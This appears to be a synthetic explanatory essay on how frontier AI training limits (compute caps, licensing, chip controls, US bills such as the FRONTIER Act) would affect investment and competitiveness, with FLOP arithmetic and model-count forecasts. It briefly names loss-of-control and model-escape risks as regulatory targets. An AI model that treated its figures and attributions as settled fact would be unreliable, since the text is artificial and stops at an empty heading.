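# The economic reach of limits on frontier AI training

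## What training limits are and why their narrowness is disputed

Limits on frontier AI training are rules that restrict how developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and policy groups propose them to guard against a few very large dangers, above all that people lose control of an advanced system or that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. Most proposals would restrict only the largest training runs, which a handful of firms carry out, and leave everyday uses of AI alone, so supporters call the limits narrow. Critics answer that those few runs produce the systems that firms and states use to compete, so the effects of limiting them would spread through the whole economy.

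### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Most are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. The developer sets these values in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and after every batch an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Capability improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and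 colleagues.

Deployment means making a trained model available to users, inside or outside the firm. Running the model is called inference, and it is mostly what customers pay for. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of the developer Anthropic, lists charges per token, fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity and monthly subscriptions. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that more than half of the company's revenue comes from business customers and its coding tool, and that revenue grows as customers give the models longer tasks that use more tokens. The developer pays to train a model before it can sell it, then earns the money back through inference. A limit on new training therefore affects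 the next model but leaves the current one on the market.

Regulators who want to single out the largest training runs need a measure of size, and nearly all proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a count, like kilometres driven, and says nothing about speed. For a language model a common rule of thumb gives

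training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for that run, and ten thousand such chips would need 17 days.

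The compute count is only an indirect measure of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), describes it as a first filter, because more compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. The count is also practical, because compute comes from physical chips that have a concentrated supply chain and that an inspector can find and count.

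### The kinds of limit

A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap lower than the compute developers commonly use today.

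A training licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before starting a run or releasing the resulting model. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a licensing tier below the ban, where runs may go ahead with approval and monitoring. A US executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). But in the same month, the government directed one leading developer to apply for licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

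A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than the size of its training run. Testers measure an ability, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, and a result above a set level triggers duties or a ban. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the results determine whether the developer may continue with a model at all.

A floor on inference compute requires operators to use at least a stated share of their computing power to run existing models. Under a floor of 80%, a firm with 100,000 chips could train on at most 20,000 of them. The floor slows training but does not cap its size, because a developer could still reach any total amount of compute by training for longer.

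Chip controls target the supply of hardware. Governments may restrict exports of AI chips, or register the chips and check how owners use them. Scher and colleagues would use these controls to enforce their cap, but a state can also use them alone to hold back a rival.

### The case for a narrow agreement

Supporters of a narrow treaty want states to bind themselves only on dangers that cross borders and to keep control over everything else. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, ICT4Peace Foundation, July 2026) is the fullest recent version of this position. It proposes binding rules on two dangers, that people lose control of the most advanced systems and that someone uses such a system for a biological, cyber or military attack. The rules would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that have also demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state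 of the art. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as test methods and the format of incident reports, and would keep full discretion over deployment rules, content, data, procurement and industrial strategy.

Stauffacher takes banking as his model. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments left most banking supervision national. Through the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, they agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Those banks must hold extra capital, accept tighter supervision and plan for their own orderly failure. Supervisors identify them by size and by judgements about how connected, complex and replaceable they are, and Stauffacher wants compute and capability to be used in the same way for AI.

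He also argues that a state gives up no meaningful sovereignty by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would wreck every country's development. He thinks rivals could accept the obligations because they depend on what a system can do and apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. But most countries have no frontier developers, and he says they will refuse a treaty that looks like an attempt by the leaders to stop others from catching up. He therefore thinks the treaty must include funded access to AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised to share peaceful nuclear technology.

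What belongs in the core is less settled than the paper suggests. Stauffacher and the GCSP article both draw on the same report, a global compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, but the GCSP article includes mass persuasion and manipulation among the four shared dangers, while Stauffacher lists military harm instead. A state that agreed to govern "persuasion" would be accepting something much closer to ordinary content policy.

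In political science, a sovereignty cost is the freedom of decision a state gives up when it accepts an international obligation. The idea is central to Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's 2000 account of why states choose strict or loose agreements, which *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) explains and adopts. In this account, agreements vary in how far they legally oblige the parties, how precise their rules are, and how much authority they delegate to a third party to interpret and apply them. "Hard" law is high on all three. It makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, but it restricts what states may do in areas they care about, invites long and fierce bargaining, and adapts poorly when circumstances change. Softer agreements have lower sovereignty costs but bind states less. Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be high in matters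 of national security and low in technical ones. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies the same trade-off to AI and associates delegation with high sovereignty costs.

By these measures, the core of Stauffacher's proposal is fairly hard law. It is binding, specifies a number, and delegates review of that number to a United Nations scientific panel. It also concerns security as much as technology. If states would nonetheless give up little sovereignty by accepting it, that must be because it covers so little.

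Finke thinks the burden a treaty places on governments depends partly on whether they can leave it. Governments' views of AI change quickly, so he expects them to prefer a treaty that allows exit. He argues that the conditions for relaxing a limit should first track the real level of risk and second preserve sovereignty. He also expects governments to tolerate more intrusion the more they fear the danger. States that feared nuclear war took the unprecedented step of accepting international inspectors.

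### Scope, stringency and economic reach

"Narrow" can describe three different properties of a rule, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. Scope is the set of activities that the rule names. Stringency is how much the people within its scope must change what they do. (Treaty scholars have a related concept, "depth", which Shaffer and Pollack explain as how much an agreement requires states to change their behaviour from the status quo.) Economic reach is the share of investment, output and competitive position that the rule changes, whether or not its text names them.

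Suppose a country has a million companies, which together invest $1,000 billion a year. Five of them develop frontier models and invest $250 billion of that, nearly all of it in data centres and chips. A law that applied only to those five would cover a tiny share of companies. If it required them to notify a regulator of each large training run, they would hire some compliance staff and investment would hardly change. But if it banned them from training anything larger than their present models, and they cancelled two fifths of their planned investment in response, the country's total investment would fall by $100 billion, or a tenth. Builders, chip makers and power companies would lose orders even though the law didn't apply to them.

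Other combinations are possible, as some invented rules show.

| Rule | Scope | Stringency | Economic reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers must report each large training run | Narrow | Low | Small |
| Five developers may train nothing larger than their present models | Narrow | High | Large |
| Every company with a chatbot must tell users that it is a machine | Wide | Low | Small |
| Nobody may train a model specifically to design nerve agents | Narrow | High | Small |

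Even a total ban on nerve-agent models would cost the economy almost nothing, because hardly anyone earns a legitimate living from them. Supporters of a narrow treaty tend to compare it to that kind of ban, while critics compare it to a ban on larger models. Both bans are narrow in scope, so counting the firms or systems a treaty names cannot show which comparison is right.

The banking analogy has the same gap. It shows how to select a small group for special treatment, but not what to require of that group. The Basel standards are moderate, requiring the largest banks to hold more capital but letting them keep lending. A cap that forbids a training run outright is far more stringent. Stauffacher specifies with some care which systems his core would cover but says little about what their developers would have to do, so the economic reach of his proposal remains open.

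### The objection

The critics' case fits into a short argument.

1. A training limit that protects against catastrophe has to bind the most capable AI systems.
2. The most capable systems drive the competitiveness of the firms that sell them and of the states that rely on them.
3. A rule that binds what drives competitiveness changes a large share of investment, output and competitive position.
4. So a training limit that is narrow in scope is broad in economic reach.

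Supporters of training limits intend them to be narrow. Stauffacher, for example, wants a threshold that captures "only the very top of the frontier" and omits the broader tier of general-purpose models.

For the second, critics can point to developers' revenue and states' conduct. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, that a supplier state can now revoke it, and that all but a handful of countries can only partly replace it with their own systems. Stauffacher observes that the ambition to train frontier-class models at home leads states to compete and makes them less willing to accept outside safety constraints. Even Finke, who wants to make a treaty workable, assumes that its signatories would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth.

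The third premise depends on how strict the limit is. A duty to report binds a developer but changes little, so the argument has force against caps, licences that officials may refuse, and capability thresholds that trigger a ban. The conclusion also follows only if "the most capable systems" refers to the same systems in the first two premises. If the models that could cause a catastrophe were different from the models that earn the money, or if firms could compete just as well with models below the limit, each premise could be true under its own reading of that phrase and the conclusion would not follow.

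The argument does not show that a training limit is a mistake, since a broad rule can still be justified. Scher and colleagues take roughly that position. They say their agreement would preserve access to current AI applications, but concede that it would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They favour it because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. The objection concerns whether a government understands what it is signing. Under Stauffacher's treaty a state keeps full legal discretion over its industrial strategy, but if the conclusion holds and the core includes a strict cap, the treaty has already settled much of what that strategy would have covered.

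## Compute caps: which training runs they bind, now and later

A compute cap is a single number, and its economic reach depends on which training runs exceed it. Those runs change every year as hardware and algorithms improve.

### Counting the operations

The compute that a run uses follows from its hardware:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so half is a good result. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at half utilisation perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training, the chips run twice as fast and need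 about two years. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would count each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer could not fit more operations under the cap by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the other extreme, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The table gives the time each size of cluster would need at 16-bit precision and half utilisation, if a single run could use all the chips at once.

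| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |
| 1.5 million | 13 seconds | 22 minutes | 4 hours | 37 hours |

Lawmakers have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A narrow definition makes a threshold easier to avoid. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a list of ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold, including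 fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a finished one. Regulators also depend on developers' own compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

### What happens above each line

The compute thresholds now in law place extra duties on developers that cross them but don't stop them from training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and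 report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Treaty proposals would ban training runs above thresholds that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. One bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷ with licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁷ would have stopped no publicly known run. But training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would go from Grok 4's level to 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months.

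### A ban below existing models

Scher and colleagues drafted the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some existing models were trained with more compute than that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Anthropic spent "a few tens of millions" of dollars on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

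MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would take, either. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next token, which is hard to translate into real abilities, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the right response is to brake. It also thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It expects any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model than it did in 2025.

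This reasoning supports caution more than it supports any particular figure. MIRI calls 10²⁴ FLOP its current best guess and describes it as a gamble that this is too little compute for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for a limit below the existing maximum. The AI draft is gentler in that it would not require anyone to delete a model.

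MIRI's draft sets a second threshold below the ban, at 10²² FLOP. Developers could train freely below it. Between the two thresholds, they would have to declare each run in advance and hand over the training code, the data and a compute estimate. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. If cost falls in proportion to compute, a run at 10²² FLOP costs about ten thousand dollars. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* credits such thresholds with sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers. That is true at 10²⁶ FLOP, but many university departments could afford a run that would need the inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft.

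The draft's exemptions soften the immediate effect. People could keep using every model from before the agreement, including those far above 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train them further with up to 10²³. The treaty's technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exemption might permit runs above the ban under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs below it. The United States and China could each veto any exemption. A hospital supplier in a third country would therefore keep the AI tools it has, while its right to train a much larger successor would depend on two other governments. (The draft also limits chips and research, which widens its reach further.)

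### How many models lie above each line

In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States; ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China; Mistral in France; and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Another 22 models may also have exceeded that threshold, but their developers had published too little to tell. Only two models were estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

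Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They projected that the compute used for AI would increase about fourfold a year and assigned 40% of it, later 30%, to training models for release. They split that share among model sizes the way developers did from 2017 to 2023, when roughly nine tenths of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The table compares their median forecasts, with 90% intervals, with the counts from mid-2025. The count above 10²⁴ is from Scher and colleagues, and the others are from Epoch AI.

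| Threshold | Models above it, mid-2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | at least 324 | – | – |
| 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 | – | – |
| 10²⁵ | 33 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports this with a separate forecast based on investment in the largest computing clusters. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Its central scenario assumed that the largest runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. The November 2026 figure of fivefold growth suggests that the trend has held.

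These forecasts are rough. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Both forecasts cover only "notable" models, so they probably miss many smaller ones. They also count models rather than firms, and one developer may release several. But neither includes companies that modify someone else's model, and the EU's rules may also cover those companies.

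Even so, they weaken a common defence of the 10²⁶ threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the burden low because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. That may well remain true of frontier runs, but it is already doubtful for runs above 10²⁶, because the threshold is fixed while the compute used at the frontier keeps growing.

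Compute is also a poor guide to which of the top models is the most capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, was probably below the 10²⁶ line. Grok 4 was well above that line, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

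### Why a fixed number does not stay narrow

Two trends act on any fixed threshold. Training runs grow, so more of them cross the line. Algorithms and data improve, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model. The first trend matters most for laws like the EU's, which attach duties to each model above the line and therefore cover more models every year. The second matters most for a ban. If a government wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, and developers learn to produce it with less compute, the government has to lower the cap. When efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the cap that holds capability constant after t years is

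original cap ÷ rᵗ.

If r is 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP must fall by a factor of 27 over three years, to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2025, 33 known models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Between 50 and more than 300 were above the lower cap, many of them from developers that had never built a frontier model.

The threefold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. It covered only pre-training. More recent estimates tend to be higher. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar ability and gets a median of about tenfold, though from little data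 and by a method it calls "quite unreliable".

The highest of the prominent figures comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. For several capability levels, Scher found the least compute any model had needed to reach each one and measured how fast that minimum fell. One way of averaging the results gave 60-fold a year and another gave 16-fold. Individual results ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold. A critic replied that a method with such a spread cannot be trusted for any particular number, but agreed that threefold was too low. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

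Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviewed this literature, including his own earlier work, and estimated a rate of about tenfold a year once post-training is included. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and he describes the evidence as shoddy. The choice of rate matters greatly for a cap because any error compounds each year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
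|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²² | 15 days |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |

At tenfold, a cap that initially bound a dozen developers would, three years later, bind anyone able to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for two weeks.

If governments leave the cap unchanged, it loosens as training methods improve. After three years of tenfold annual gains, a permitted run of 10²⁵ FLOP would match what 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the largest known run, achieves with today's methods. MIRI's safety margin would shrink in the same way. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to one of 10²⁶ in 2025, a level that perhaps two models had then exceeded. This is a large part of why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. *The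 Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

There are reasons to think that progress would slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few innovations that help large runs far more than small ones. It estimates a total improvement of perhaps twentyfold over ten years for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, capability would eventually stop growing if compute did. Recent efficiency gains also come partly from distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of larger ones, and a cap would cut off the supply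 of new large models to learn from.

Neither consideration makes a fixed cap safe. The experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho points out that its conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating the results by five more orders of magnitude. He also suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, and data can improve without larger runs. Researchers confined to small runs would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at that scale. Algorithmic progress under a cap is probably slower than tenfold a year, but nobody has observed the rate. Even if it were twofold a year, a government would have to cut its cap to an eighth in three years to hold capability constant.

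### Moving thresholds and rules for large developers

One remedy is to let officials revise the cap. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Revision solves the technical problem but creates a political one, because how much sovereignty a state gives up then depends more on who can change the cap than on where it starts. A state that joins a treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ may find itself under a cap of 10²³ a few years later, with far more of its companies affected, and it would have little say in the change if it were not on the council.

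Another option is to tie the threshold to the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that applies to every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. Such a rule stays narrow because its threshold rises with the largest training run. Starting from Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with fivefold annual growth it would rise to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years.

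A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run works for reporting and testing if the danger lies in new abilities, since regulators can concentrate on models whose abilities nobody has seen before. It does not work if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen would drop out of the rule once larger models overtook it, just as it became cheap enough for many more people to train. Nor can such a threshold cap the size of training runs, since it rises whenever the largest run does.

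Rules can also apply to developers instead of models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state, treats choosing a threshold as deciding which entities should have which obligations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models now matter more than they did. It lists revenue and spending as other common triggers. An auditor can read both from a company's accounts, and neither changes when algorithms improve. A developer-based rule can also cover a firm's security and its internal use of AI, whatever the size of its models.

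Thresholds based on money have flaws too. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so a fixed sum pays for more than three times as much compute after three years, even before counting any gains from algorithms. A revenue test misses a small laboratory that builds something dangerous before it has many customers.

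California's current law combines the two approaches, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest. The law is therefore narrow, and because it mostly requires developers to publish and report, its economic reach is probably small. The same design would fail for a ban, which would still have to specify the training runs that large developers may not carry out. That would again require a compute threshold, and what the threshold covers would drift over time. If the ban exempted small firms, any of them could raise a million dollars and train the model that large firms were forbidden to build.

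## Licences and approval before training or release

A compute cap stops every training run above its threshold, whether or not the resulting model would be dangerous. Under a licensing system, officials judge each case, so they can approve one model and hold back another of the same size. Licensing should in principle cost the economy less than a cap, but the actual cost depends on how officials decide and how long they take.

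### From application to decision

Lawmakers must first define who has to apply. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which the developer Anthropic published in June 2026, would cover firms that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Every covered firm needs lawyers, testers and record-keepers. A firm with one model needs nearly as many as a firm with ten, so this fixed cost burdens the smallest covered firms most.

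The applicant then supplies evidence. Before release, evaluators can test the finished model. Anthropic wants them to look for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the planned compute, the code, the data and the firm's security, and guess at the rest from the previous model. Even tests of finished models are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Until they do, a developer cannot predict whether its model will pass.

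A government agency, a court or a government-authorised private evaluator may make the decision. How much discretion they have depends on the standard they apply. Under the FRONTIER Act (2026), the main bill on frontier AI in the US House of Representatives, evaluators would assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a model meets this standard, because they would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

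Waiting times differ widely between regimes. The US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. He adds that AI models could hardly write code four years earlier and now write most of it at the leading AI firms. At that rate of progress, a model that waited as long as a drug would be obsolete before it went on sale.

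A delay of a given length harms a developer more before training than before release. Suppose a developer brings out a new model every six months and each review takes two. If the review comes before release, the developer can train the next model in the meantime. Customers get each model two months late, but they still get one every six months. If officials instead review each training run, and require test results from the previous model before approving the next, the cycle lengthens to eight months. After three years the developer has finished four models instead of six. Its chips may also stand idle during each review. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a cluster of 100,000 costs about $3.1 billion. If the chips last five years, two idle months waste about $100 million, though the developer could avoid much of that by using them for inference.

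A developer that is denied approval to release a trained model may lose everything it spent on training. It may be able to add safeguards and apply again, and it can keep using the model internally unless the rule also covers internal use. A developer that is denied approval before training loses the planned product but avoids the cost of training it.

A developer that needs a licence must wait for approval, whereas one subject to a veto may proceed unless an official objects. An overworked agency therefore delays safe models under a licensing rule and lets dangerous ones through under a veto.

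### What the American proposals would require

None of the main American proposals would require developers to get approval before each training run, and most are closer to a veto than a licence.

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft in his June essay and wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. An independent party would have to test each model, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's framework, which accompanied the essay, is looser than the comparison suggests. Developers would publish test results when they release a model. An agency could step in if a developer skipped the tests, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, block its further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict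 a model already on sale. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power, such as making it sue for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

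Safety advocates attacked the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft omits some of what the company wants to see in law and also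 promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers would have to register before they develop, release or operate such a model, but registering only requires them to file ownership and contact details and pay a fee. The Act would license evaluators instead of models. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because it lets methods change as models do. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that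 industry complained about the audits and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft.

The Act's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so it could suspend a developer's cheaper distilled models too. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Officials could raise the Act's compute threshold to keep the Act narrow as training runs grow, but they could not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

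After calling for a slower pace in September, Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. This would happen inside a company before any release, so a speed limit has to restrict development itself. It would amount to a training licence only if an official had to approve each step.

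| Proposal | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Inspectors must approve each run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Models from before the treaty stay in use |
| Anthropic's June framework | No approval needed | Mandatory tests, and an agency may block or reverse a release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | No approval needed | A court may block a model at Commerce's request |
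| FRONTIER Act | Registration, and Commerce may suspend development | Published report, and Commerce may suspend release |
| Amodei's November outline | Speed limits on self-improving AI | Testing and auditing |

### The June 2026 shutdown

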